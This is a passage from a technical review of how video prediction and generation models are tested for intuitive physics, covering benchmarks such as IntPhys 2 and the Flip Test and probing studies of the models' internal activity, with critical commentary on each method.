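|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

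V-JEPA was not reliably better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. Apart from colour, it did well when a violation concerned one object's existence or shape and badly when two objects had to interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that such interactions may be rare in the training videos or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn about them.

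V-JEPA probably fails the InfLevel-lab tests because it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. In those tests an earlier clip shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and a network that has not retained this information cannot predict what should happen next. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether V-JEPA represents gravity or solidity. When the team relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks, which means that the relabelled pairs were no longer properly matched.

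On IntPhys's private test set, which has 3,600 videos per principle, the largest V-JEPA was wrong on at most 0.3 per cent of pairs. People in an earlier study were wrong on 12.5 to 30 per cent. V-JEPA's lead was much smaller on single videos. Its error rate was 19 per cent for permanence, against 24 for people, 22 against 26 for shape, and 30 against 38 for continuity. When a continuity violation happened behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate was 44 per cent and people's was 47, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

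### Was it the representation space?

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting in a learned representation space. Their main evidence is that VideoMAEv2, which also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos but predicts pixels, scored only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which process video but answer in text. The team could not measure the language models' prediction error, so it showed them each pair of videos and asked which was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which counted as errors. Newer models have since replaced both language models, and the team warned that these poor results did not show that pixel predictors or language models could never succeed.

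Other experiments suggest that the result does not depend on one lucky choice of training setup. A V-JEPA with only 115 million weights scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys, and hiding random patches instead of large regions lowered accuracy by only about five points. With 128 hours of distinct video, accuracy stayed above 70 per cent for every principle in IntPhys, although training repeated those hours until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage. The kind of video mattered more, as a model trained only on short clips of people performing specified movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

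The team concluded from this that a network can acquire intuitive physics without hard-wired knowledge of objects. The evidence is good for permanence and continuity in simple scenes, but the claim about representation space is less secure. Later in 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues reported in *IntPhys 2* that Cosmos-Predict1-4B scored 85 per cent on the original IntPhys. They classed Cosmos as a pixel predictor because it predicts inside the compressed format of a picture generator. By that classification, a pixel predictor can do well on the benchmark that V-JEPA had nearly solved.

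### IntPhys 2 and the fall to near chance

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because the original had become too easy. Its 1,416 videos, made with the video game software Unreal Engine, show realistic rooms and landscapes with shadows and textured objects. In every scene something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. Objects generally stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. It tests the principles of permanence, continuity, solidity and *immutability*, which means that objects keep their shape and structure.

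As in PLATO's test set, the videos come in sets of four. In one set, for example, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. It should change course if there is a brick and roll straight on if there isn't, so its movement alone doesn't determine whether a video is physically possible.

For the human scores, three people rated each video from "completely implausible" to "very plausible", and the majority decided. All scores below are from 2025.

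| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The main-set scores overstate how well the models did, because most of them ran about a dozen times with different settings and the table gives the best run. People also had the harder task of judging videos one at a time, while the predictive models compared pairs. On single videos, the models' accuracy was even closer to chance.

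The results don't show clearly which of the changes caused V-JEPA's low scores. Moving cameras cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were also near chance when the camera stood still. Visual complexity doesn't explain it well either, since V-JEPA 2 scored 54 per cent on the easy scenes, which contain plain coloured shapes, and 59 per cent on the hard, realistic ones. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory is the cause. A model that handles 16 frames at a time can cover a long disappearance only by skipping frames, which loses the detail of the motion. They did not test this by changing only how long an object stayed hidden. Scores were higher on some subsets, such as 75 per cent for V-JEPA 2 on continuity with a moving camera, but these subsets are small and the team advises caution.

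The answers to the held-out set remain private, so researchers can get a score only by submitting predictions to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. Most results from 2026 on the same videos concern what can be read from the networks' internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026) reports that probes trained to tell possible from impossible videos reached between 55 and 68 per cent accuracy for every video model tested. That is slightly better than surprise scores did in 2025 and far below human accuracy.

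### A ball, a platform and a gap

Even on a matched pair, a model can answer correctly for reasons other than physics, because the two events often involve different amounts of motion. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) separates physical possibility from amount of motion. A simulated ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The ball can physically stop only if there is a platform and keep falling only if there is an opening.

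A model that had learned about solidity and support should make larger errors on the fall when there is a platform and on the stop when there is a gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the stop in both settings, so its surprise score was positive over the gap and negative on the platform.

As with the ball that rolled behind a wall, the score combines an error from the violation, v, with an error from the motion, m, here from stopping. If v and m are the same in both settings, the score is v + m over the gap and v − m on the platform. A negative score on the platform means that m is larger than v, so V-JEPA 2's error depended more on the kind of motion than on whether the motion was possible. A benchmark with only the gap would have made the model look competent.

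Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose a single surprise cutoff, above which a video counted as impossible. This cutoff classified 80.7 per cent of the gap videos correctly but only 27.1 per cent of the platform videos, an average of 53.9 per cent. It flagged about 69 per cent of the physically possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. The experiment used one family of simulated scenes, and the platform and the gap inevitably look different, so it does not prove that V-JEPA 2 has learned nothing about support.

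Their tests of ordinary motion support the same conclusion. In 192 videos of physical interactions, they replaced short stretches with a single repeated frame. The average prediction error went up, even though a frozen picture should be easy to predict. The scoring method lets some information about the target frames leak into the context, so this comparison is less clean than the one with the platform.

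### Teleported objects and changed colours

One way to check that a model responds to physics in particular is to add a change that is visible but not physically impossible in the same way. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, published in March, did this with a small network that has about 15 million weights. Like V-JEPA, LeWorldModel predicts representations, but it also takes account of actions. It turns each frame into a single list of numbers, z, and predicts the next list from the current one and the action that an agent takes. Its training objective has two parts:

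loss = ‖predicted z − actual z‖² + λ × SIGReg

The SIGReg term penalises the network unless its lists, taken together, spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Giving every frame the same list would make the first part zero but the SIGReg term large, so the network cannot collapse and still score well. The network therefore doesn't need V-JEPA's slowly moving target, whose success theorists only partly understand.

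Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel's prediction error when objects teleported and when they abruptly changed colour, in three simulated environments. Both events should raise the error if the model reacts to any sudden change in the picture, but teleporting should raise it more if the model mainly tracks where things are. The researchers concluded that the model reliably detects physically implausible events.

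A colour change is an awkward control, though, because objects do not normally change colour, and infant researchers treat colour constancy as an expectation in its own right. Hristov and colleagues' findings on the released LeWorldModel make the results harder to interpret. The model clearly uses actions, since its error rose when they gave it the reverse of the actual action. But its error also rose when they changed only an object's colour. The particular colour mattered too. In an environment where an agent pushes a block, they recoloured the block either the agent's blue or an unfamiliar orange, keeping the size of the change in the picture the same. Blue gave the higher error in 233 of 256 episodes. Colour may help the model tell the agent from the block, which would partly justify the reaction, but a large error from LeWorldModel is not by itself evidence of a physical violation.

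### Measuring surprise where the violation is visible

V-JEPA's usual score averages the error over the whole picture, although a violation may occupy only a small part of it. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026), Xu and Cai measured the error only where and when the violation is visible. They found the first frame in which the event's main object differs between the possible and impossible videos. From that frame on, they marked every patch in which the object's outlines differ. The *local* surprise score uses only those patches, while the *global* score uses the whole picture.

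The two scores can have opposite signs. In one pair the local score was 0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169, so only the local measure got the pair right. V-JEPA divides each frame into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. If the violation covered, say, six of them, an average score of only about −0.02 across the other 190 would be enough to produce that global score. In another pair the local score was −0.0318 and the global score was 0.0007, so the global measure was right, but its correct answer came entirely from elsewhere in the picture.

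Xu and Cai counted such cases across 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the dataset made for PLATO. They tested an early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA that they were training on video from cameras worn by young children.

| | Global correct | Global wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local correct | 47 | 24 | 71 |
| Local wrong | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 66 | 84 | 150 |

The local and global scores gave different results on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. Local accuracy was 71/150, about 47 per cent, and global accuracy was 66/150, or 44 per cent. Both are below chance, but random guessing on 150 pairs would usually get between about 63 and 87 right, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The table therefore shows that the choice of measure often changes the result for a pair, but it does not show that global averaging had concealed knowledge the model had.

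The local measure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered other models' scores. On continuity, the large V-JEPA trained on internet video rose from about 68 to 73 per cent. A small V-JEPA trained on a different set of children's recordings fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening. On directional inertia, all four models scored below 50 per cent on both measures.

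Motion can still affect the local score, because the marked patches may contain a moving object only in the possible video. Xu and Cai suggest that this explains some negative local scores but have not tested it. Surprise outside the marked patches can also be relevant, because the target encoder processes the whole clip and its representation of one patch can carry information about what happened in another.

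### LikePhys: surprise scores for video generators

Models that generate video from a written description are harder to test this way, because many do not predict future frames from past ones. Most are *diffusion models*, which are trained to identify random noise added to real videos. To make a new video, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps.

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, October 2025) measures surprise by the model's error in predicting noise added to a video. The test adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible video and compares the two errors. The error should be lower for the video that is more likely under the model. In theory, the error only sets a limit on how unlikely a video is under the model, so the comparison is approximate.

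A pair counts as wrong if the error on the possible video is at least as large as the error on the impossible one. The *Plausibility Preference Error* is the share of wrong pairs, where 50 per cent is chance and lower is better. The benchmark has 12 simulated scenarios, including colliding balls, draped cloth, dripping water and moving shadows.

In October 2025, Hunyuan T2V had the lowest average error of 12 generators, at 43.6 per cent, and AnimateDiff had the highest, at 60.8 per cent. Error rates also varied widely between scenes. Wan2.1-T2V-14B was wrong on only 13 per cent of pairs with a swinging pendulum but on 64 per cent with a flowing river. CogVideoX-2B was wrong on 83 per cent of pairs in which a ball strikes a pyramid of objects. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate that high suggests that some other feature of the impossible videos made their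 noise easier to predict. Yuan and colleagues kept objects, lighting and camera the same within each comparison, but the motion could still differ, as it did with the ball and platform.

They also report that their ranking of the models agrees well with people's judgements of how physically correct the generated videos look. This supports using the average to compare generators, even if a score on a single scenario is hard to interpret.

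### The Flip Test: does the prediction change when the future does?

In a surprise test, researchers supply both outcomes and the model only has to respond differently to them. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) instead made video generators produce the outcome. Each model receives a single starting frame and a neutral description of the set-up. In one frame, a box sits at the edge of a table with slightly less than half its width over the edge, so it will stay. In an almost identical frame, slightly more than half hangs over, so it will fall. Two vision-language models then describe what happens in each generated video.

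The test has 1,680 starting frames and three levels:

- **Pairs.** A model passes a pair only if it produces the right outcome for both frames. Random guessing passes 25 per cent of pairs, and giving the same outcome every time passes none.
- **Controls.** Four frames move the box by equal steps, and only the middle step crosses the tipping point. The score is how often the outcome changes at that step minus how often it changes at the other two.
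- **Sweeps.** Thirty closely spaced positions show where the predicted outcome changes and how sharply.

All 11 generators did badly. The best, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 31.3 per cent of pairs based on real-world scenes and 5.3 per cent of simulated pairs, an average of 18.3 per cent. No model did better on the simulated pairs. Models that tend to generate the same outcome for both frames would be expected to score this far below chance, but unclear videos and disagreements between the judges also counted as failures. Most of the "real-world" frames, 241 of 300, are edited photographs or staged synthetic pictures.

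The controls are more informative because they do not depend on a model getting any particular frame right. The generated outcome changed about as often when the box stayed on the same side of the tipping point as when it crossed. The share of videos showing the event barely changed from one end of a sweep to the other. Larger models, newer versions and extra training on physics helped little.

Luo and colleagues then looked for the stage where the generators fail. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, answered in text from the same frames. It changed its answer at 61 per cent of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15 per cent of the others. A coding agent that measured the objects in the picture placed the tipping point close to its true position, and passing its measurements to a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The starting frame therefore contains enough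 information to predict the outcome.

Drawing the outcome is a smaller obstacle. When the prompt stated what would happen, the best generator's pair accuracy rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent. It still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, so some of the original failures may have come from an inability to draw the event. Most of the rest must come from an earlier stage. Either the generators never extract the position of the box precisely enough, or they represent it but don't use it when generating the video. The output looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing between them requires examining the generators' internal activity.

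## Inside video models: where physical information can be read

A video model that fails a surprise test may lack the information it needs, or it may have it but not use it. In 2026 several groups trained probes on video models to find out which. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) recorded the layer-by-layer activity of encoders from V-JEPA 2, the successor of V-JEPA, and from VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels and had scored close to chance on surprise tests.

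### A jump a third of the way in

Both encoders are *transformers*. They divide a clip into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, which every layer updates. Joseph and colleagues' simplest probe averages these lists over the whole clip and applies a linear classifier. They trained one probe per layer to distinguish possible from impossible videos in IntPhys.

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were little more accurate than chance. About a third of the way through the model, their accuracy rose sharply from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. This happened in all three sizes of the model, and separately for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. The team calls this depth the *Physics Emergence Zone*. The largest VideoMAEv2 has a similar jump, but the smaller versions do not show it reliably.

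Accuracy peaks in the middle third of the encoder and then declines towards the output. The team suggests that the last layers serve the training objective, which does not require the network to keep everything about each object. To check whether the middle layers are also more useful for prediction, they trained a predictor from scratch on each layer of the smallest of the three models and ran the usual surprise test on each one. Predictors trained on the middle layers scored best. The predictor trained on the first layer also did well, although the probe had failed there. A predictor is a network with its own layers, so it can work out information that is only implicit in the first layer. A failed linear probe therefore means only that the information is not yet in a simple form.

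A probe that detects shuffled frames also showed the jump at that depth, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising everyday actions did not. Detecting shuffled frames and judging IntPhys videos both depend on how events fit together across the whole clip.

### Speed early, direction late

To find out which physical quantities become readable, Joseph and colleagues made 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, using eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from the jump onwards.

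Before the jump, each patch contains only part of the information about direction. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, the jump comes between layers 7 and 8. After that, a single patch is often enough to read direction, and a probe trained on one half of the picture works much better on the other half. Speed probably appears in earlier layers because it requires less coordination. All the clips are equally long, so a faster ball changes more of the picture, while direction depends on where each change happened relative to the previous one.

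Acceleration becomes readable no later than velocity, and the team concludes that the model does not derive one from the other. Their clips cannot establish this, because the ball in the acceleration clips always starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate a for a fixed time t. It travels a distance of ½at² and reaches a final speed of at, both of which are proportional to a. A probe that reads only the distance or the final speed would therefore appear to read acceleration. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate these quantities.

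### Do the two readings overlap?

Since direction and physical possibility become readable at the same depth, the network might use one to work out the other. Joseph and colleagues looked for shared structure by comparing the probes' weights. Each set of weights points in some direction in the space of 1,024 activations, and several sets together span a *subspace*. They computed

overlap = ‖Q_Dᵀ Q_P‖² / k_P

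where the columns of Q_D and Q_P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the direction and possibility subspaces, k_P is the number of dimensions of the possibility subspace, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The result is the fraction of the possibility subspace that lies inside the direction subspace.

At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 dimensions and the overlap is 12.9 per cent. A random subspace of that size would give an overlap of 136/1,024 = 13.3 per cent. For speed, with 28 dimensions, the overlap is 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random subspace. The average angle between the direction and possibility subspaces is 69 degrees, where 90 would be perpendicular, or *orthogonal*. The comparison with chance is more informative than the angle, because random subspaces in a space this large are nearly orthogonal.

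This result excludes only the simplest kind of sharing, in which the same pattern of activity is used for both direction and possibility. The team goes too far in saying that it rules out reuse of direction in the judgement of possibility. A later step could compare a ball's direction before and after it passes behind a screen, and register a violation if the two differ. The judgement would then depend entirely on direction, but if the network stored the judgement along a separate axis, the overlap would still be no greater than chance. Some violations in IntPhys, such as a cube turning into a cone, also do not involve direction.

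### Suppressing local attention

Transformers move information between patches through *attention heads*. For each patch, a head computes how much information to take from every other patch. Most heads in V-JEPA 2 have a similar reach, but at the jump, some heads begin to draw mainly on nearby patches and moments.

Joseph and colleagues tested whether this local processing matters. They set the attention between nearby patches to zero, only in the layers where the jump occurs, and scaled up the remaining attention to compensate. They measured distance either in patches, on a 14-by-14 grid, or in time steps, with eight two-frame steps per clip. As a control, they measured how well a probe could classify still photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. R² is the share of the variation in direction that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for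 one that always guesses the average.

| Suppressed attention | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 1 patch | 0.96 | 71.4% | 33.8% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches or 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
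| Within 13 patches or 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

The ImageNet column shows that the milder suppressions are selective, since the network can still recognize still images even as it gets worse at interpreting events. In the last row, ImageNet accuracy collapses too, which indicates general damage.

Some of these settings suppress much more than local attention. Eight time steps give 64 ordered pairs, and suppressing attention within three steps removes 44 of them, or 69 per cent. The small masks provide better evidence. Suppressing attention within a single patch lowers the IntPhys score by seven points and leaves the ImageNet score unchanged. A useful further control would be to suppress the same amount of distant attention, or local attention in other layers.

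The table is also better evidence than the angles of how direction and possibility are related. Suppressing attention within three time steps leaves direction mostly readable but brings the judgement of possibility close to chance. The combined suppression of three patches and one step makes direction almost unreadable, while the judgement stays at 61.7 per cent. This suggests that neither reading simply depends on the other, although the two columns come from different sets of videos.

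### Steering a probe and steering a model

At the end of the jump, most units in some parts of the network respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle, as they do in parts of the primate visual system. Changing the activity within this ring alone did little to the direction that probes read. Joseph and colleagues therefore looked for more places where the network stores direction:

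1. They trained a linear probe to output sin θ and cos θ, where θ is the angle of motion.
2. They removed the part of the activity that this probe reads.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed.
4. They then changed the activity along all the collected probe directions at once, so that every probe would read a chosen target angle.

This took dozens of probe directions. At layer 8, using all of them brought the decoded angle within 0.5 degrees of the target, while using only one left it more than 80 degrees off, compared with about 90 for random guessing. The team contrasts this with language models, where changing one direction can be enough to control a behaviour such as refusal.

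Step 4 solves for activity that makes the steering probes read the target, so a tiny error on those probes would mean little. A stricter test used steering probes trained on 240 clips and an independent probe trained on 103 others. The independent probe's reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target before steering and 11.9 degrees after steering with 20 probes. With five or fewer steering probes, it stayed more than 50 degrees away. The intervention therefore also changes what a probe not used for steering reads.

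These tests all measured changes in a probe's reading, though. To show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction of motion, researchers would have to run the altered activity through the rest of the encoder and the predictor, then check that the predicted representation matches a ball rolling the new way. The number of directions in the model's activity needed to steer a probe is weak evidence of this, because the predictor may rely on only a few of them, or on others that the probes missed.

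*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) adds a vector to the activity of every patch in VideoMAE at the depth of the jump, pushing the representation towards "possible" or "impossible", and lets the remaining layers run. This changes later judgements about physics. But the method does not produce altered video frames, so it does not show that the model predicts a different event.

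The evidence is more direct for video generators. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) probed three diffusion models (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0) as the models removed noise from simulated clips. The researchers ran the same kind of probe on the noisy input to measure how much the network itself had added. At the highest noise level, the input probes were at chance for every quantity, while probes inside Wan and CogVideoX could already read basic motion. When the researchers added a probe's direction to the network's activity, the ball in the generated video could roll the opposite way, so the generator uses what the probe found, at least for rolling direction. The paper also cites Esmati and colleagues, who found that the layers where information is easiest to read need not be the ones where changing it affects the output.

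Some video generators could not predict whether a box would tip off a table. Wan and CogVideoX represent some physical quantities, so a complete lack of physical information is unlikely to explain failures like these. It is still unknown whether such models locate the edge of a box precisely enough to predict a fall.

### Does this count against a physics engine?

Some psychologists think people understand everyday physics by running a rough simulation, like a video game engine, that reuses a few variables, such as position and velocity, for many purposes. Others think people rely on separate rules of thumb for different situations. Joseph and colleagues conclude that their results favour rules of thumb as a description of video models. The models' representation of direction takes up dozens of dimensions, overlaps no more than chance with their representation of whether an event is possible,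 and spreads across the whole picture instead of staying with the object.

These are good reasons to think that V-JEPA 2 contains nothing like ADEPT, which keeps an explicit list of objects with a position and velocity for each. They are weaker evidence against simulation in general. The theory about people concerns what the mind computes, and it does not require a single neuron to hold an object's velocity. A network could do the same computation with activity spread over hundreds of units. Speed and direction also describe the activity better than horizontal and vertical velocity do. The team counts this as evidence against a physics engine, but an engine could use either pair of coordinates.

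The finding that information spreads across the picture may not hold for other kinds of model. In the generators that Kneifl and colleagues studied, a probe that read only the 1 to 2 per cent of the activity around the object did better than one that averaged over all of it. A probe could also read the object's speed from the nearby activity for a single moment, although no single frame shows speed. This looks somewhat more like a variable attached to an object, though it still falls well short of a physics engine.

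A better test would check whether the model uses the same variables for different predictions. If erasing direction from V-JEPA 2 made it wrong about collisions, rebounds and reappearances, that would be hard to explain if the model used a separate rule of thumb for each.

### Three kinds of probe on harder videos

IntPhys is an easy benchmark by current standards. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues probed six models on IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a collection that Benno Krojer and colleagues published in 2025. Three of the models belong to the V-JEPA family, two belong to the VideoMAE family, and the sixth is LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video.

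MVP was designed for models that answer questions in text. Punzo and colleagues kept 4,943 video pairs whose question is whether an event is plausible, and turned the answers into labels. Of these pairs, 2,729 come from InfLevel and 2,042 from GRASP, two benchmarks on which V-JEPA had done only moderately well in surprise tests. The other 172 come from IntPhys. A pair counts as correct only if the probe labels both videos correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

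IntPhys 2 groups clips into sets of four, two possible and two impossible, and counts a set as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. If the scores are random and there are no ties, all 4! = 24 rankings are equally likely. The two possible clips take the top two places in 2! × 2! = 4 of them, so the chance level is 1 in 6.

They used three probes. A linear probe and a small network each take the average of all patches as input. The *attentive* probe reads the patches separately and has its own attention layers, so it can compare different parts and moments of the clip. The table gives the percentage of correct sets or pairs at the best layer, averaged over three runs.

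| Model | IntPhys 2: linear | IntPhys 2: small network | IntPhys 2: attentive | MVP: linear | MVP: small network | MVP: attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
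| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Every model scores above chance with every probe, but the ranking of the models is much less certain. The IntPhys 2 test data contain only 51 sets of clips, so each set counts for two percentage points, and the three runs of V-JEPA 2 with the attentive probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The figures for LTX-Video are also the best of 40 combinations of layer and noise level, while those for the other models are the best of four layers.

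The chance level matters most for the results by depth. A quarter of the way through V-JEPA 2, the small-network probe scored 16 per cent on IntPhys 2, which is about what guessing would give on this scale. If chance were 50 per cent, the same score would suggest a strong preference for impossible videos. Three quarters of the way through, the same kind of probe scored 54 per cent. These results are consistent with a jump somewhere after the first quarter, but four measured depths are too few to locate it.

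The MVP results fit the IntPhys pattern less well. The small-network probe already got 52 per cent of pairs right, twice the chance level, at a quarter of V-JEPA 2's depth, and its score was highest at the final layer, at 86 per cent. So whether scores drop towards the output, as they did on IntPhys, depends on the videos and on what the probe can do.

### Shuffled frames and shuffled labels

An attentive probe is powerful enough to compute part of the answer itself, so Punzo and colleagues ran several controls. One control replaced each clip with a single repeated frame. Scores fell by at least 15 points in every case, so the probes rely on more than a still picture. Some scores fell below chance, and the linear probe on LTX-Video got no set right. Scores can fall below chance because the clips in a set share much of their content, and a probe fails the set if it gives a possible and an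 impossible clip the same score.

They also shuffled the order of the frames. On MVP, this lowered the small-network probes' scores by 25 to 48 points. On IntPhys 2, the effect was less consistent. In the run used for this control, the attentive probe on VideoMAE fell from 76 to 53 per cent, still about three times the chance level, and the one on V-JEPA 2.1 did not change. The team concludes that some of the success on IntPhys 2 may come from cues that do not depend on order. Such cues need not be superficial. If a brick blocks the path in one frame and the ball is beyond it in another, the two frames are evidence of a violation in either order.

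For the last control, they retrained the attentive probe with labels shuffled within each set or pair, and it scored between 8 and 20 per cent on IntPhys 2 and between 9 and 17 per cent on MVP. They take this as evidence that the probe's power alone does not explain its results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that memorised every random label in training would still have to guess on new videos and would score poorly however powerful it was. The control does help to rule out flaws in the scoring.

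The probe may have learned some of the physics from its own training data rather than reading it from the video model. The 2,965 training pairs from MVP cover the same types of question as the test pairs, and the probe has its own attention layers, so it might have learned what a violation looks like in each type. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the probe's success depends on what the video model learned.

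### Surprise near chance, probes well above it

Garrido and colleagues had credited V-JEPA's grasp of physics to predicting representations instead of pixels, mainly because VideoMAEv2 did so badly on surprise tests. Probes find physical information in the VideoMAE family all the same. These are the results for IntPhys 2:

| Test | Source | Model | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, pairs | Bordes and colleagues | VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 50% |
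| Linear probe, single clips | Hristov and colleagues | VideoMAEv2 | 49.2% | 50% |
| Linear probe, sets of four | Punzo and colleagues | VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 16.7% |
| Attentive probe, sets of four | Punzo and colleagues | VideoMAEv2 | 58.8% | 16.7% |
| Attentive probe, sets of four | Punzo and colleagues | VideoMAE | 73.9% | 16.7% |

The original VideoMAE has the highest score, but it is not the version that failed the surprise tests. The contrast is smaller for VideoMAEv2, but still large.

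The two linear results also seem to contradict each other, and the scoring may explain part of the difference. Suppose a probe gives the possible clips in one set scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the impossible ones 0.7 and 0.6, while in another set it gives the possible clips 0.4 and 0.3 and the impossible ones 0.2 and 0.1. Both sets count as correct when clips are compared within each set, because the possible clips score higher. But with a fixed cutoff at 0.5, the probe labels every clip in the first set possible and every clip in the second impossible, so it gets half of them wrong. The two groups also trained and tuned their probes differently, so the scoring may not explain all of the difference. For V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues got 57.9 per cent with a linear probe, modestly above chance and far below the 85 to 95 per cent that Joseph and colleagues reported on the easier IntPhys.

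A model can hold information about physical possibility and still show little surprise, partly because the two tests differ. The probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of labels marking what counts as impossible, while a surprise score uses none. The probe also reads activity that the encoder produced after processing the whole clip, including the outcome. For an impossible event to produce a high surprise score, the model has to form the right expectation beforehand and keep it for as long as the object is out of sight.

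Limited memory can keep a video model from detecting an impossible event. Bordes and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise throughout one simple scene in which a ball disappears. The model's context reached back far enough to include the ball before it disappeared, but when the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. They concluded that looking back almost 200 frames was too difficult for the model.

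The score can also hide a real difference. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame and found very similar curves for the possible and impossible versions of a scene. If the curves barely differ, a little noise can determine which has the higher average. This problem is probably worse for models that predict pixels, because errors in texture and lighting can easily outweigh an error about one object.

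A more interesting possibility is that the encoder contains the information but the predictor, the part of the model that makes predictions, doesn't use it. Hristov and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in V-JEPA 2. The experimental conditions and simple visual statistics accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in how much the model's error differed between possible and impossible events. Adding how far apart the encoder had placed the events improved this by only 0.3 of a percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is a correlation in one family of simulated scenes, and only an intervention could show that the predictor doesn't use the information.

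These probes read either the label "possible or impossible" or the motion of a visible object. None reads the position of a hidden object, which is what object permanence is about. A probe that read a ball's position behind a screen, using only the frames before the ball reappears, could not benefit from hindsight. If it succeeded where the surprise score failed, the case that the model holds information it doesn't use would be much stronger.

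### Irregular paths through an image encoder

A signal of impossibility may not require any knowledge of physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, looked for one in four encoders that had trained only on still images. Such an encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, z, so a video becomes a path through a space with many dimensions. The researchers expected ordinary events to trace smooth paths and violations to make the path jump or bend. With vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ as the step from one frame to the next, they took five measurements:

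- speed variation: the standard deviation of the step lengths ‖vₜ‖
- curvature: the average angle between one step and the next
- angle consistency: the standard deviation of those angles
- acceleration: the average of ‖vₜ₊₁ − vₜ‖²
- prediction error: the average distance between z and a linear prediction of it from the previous few frames

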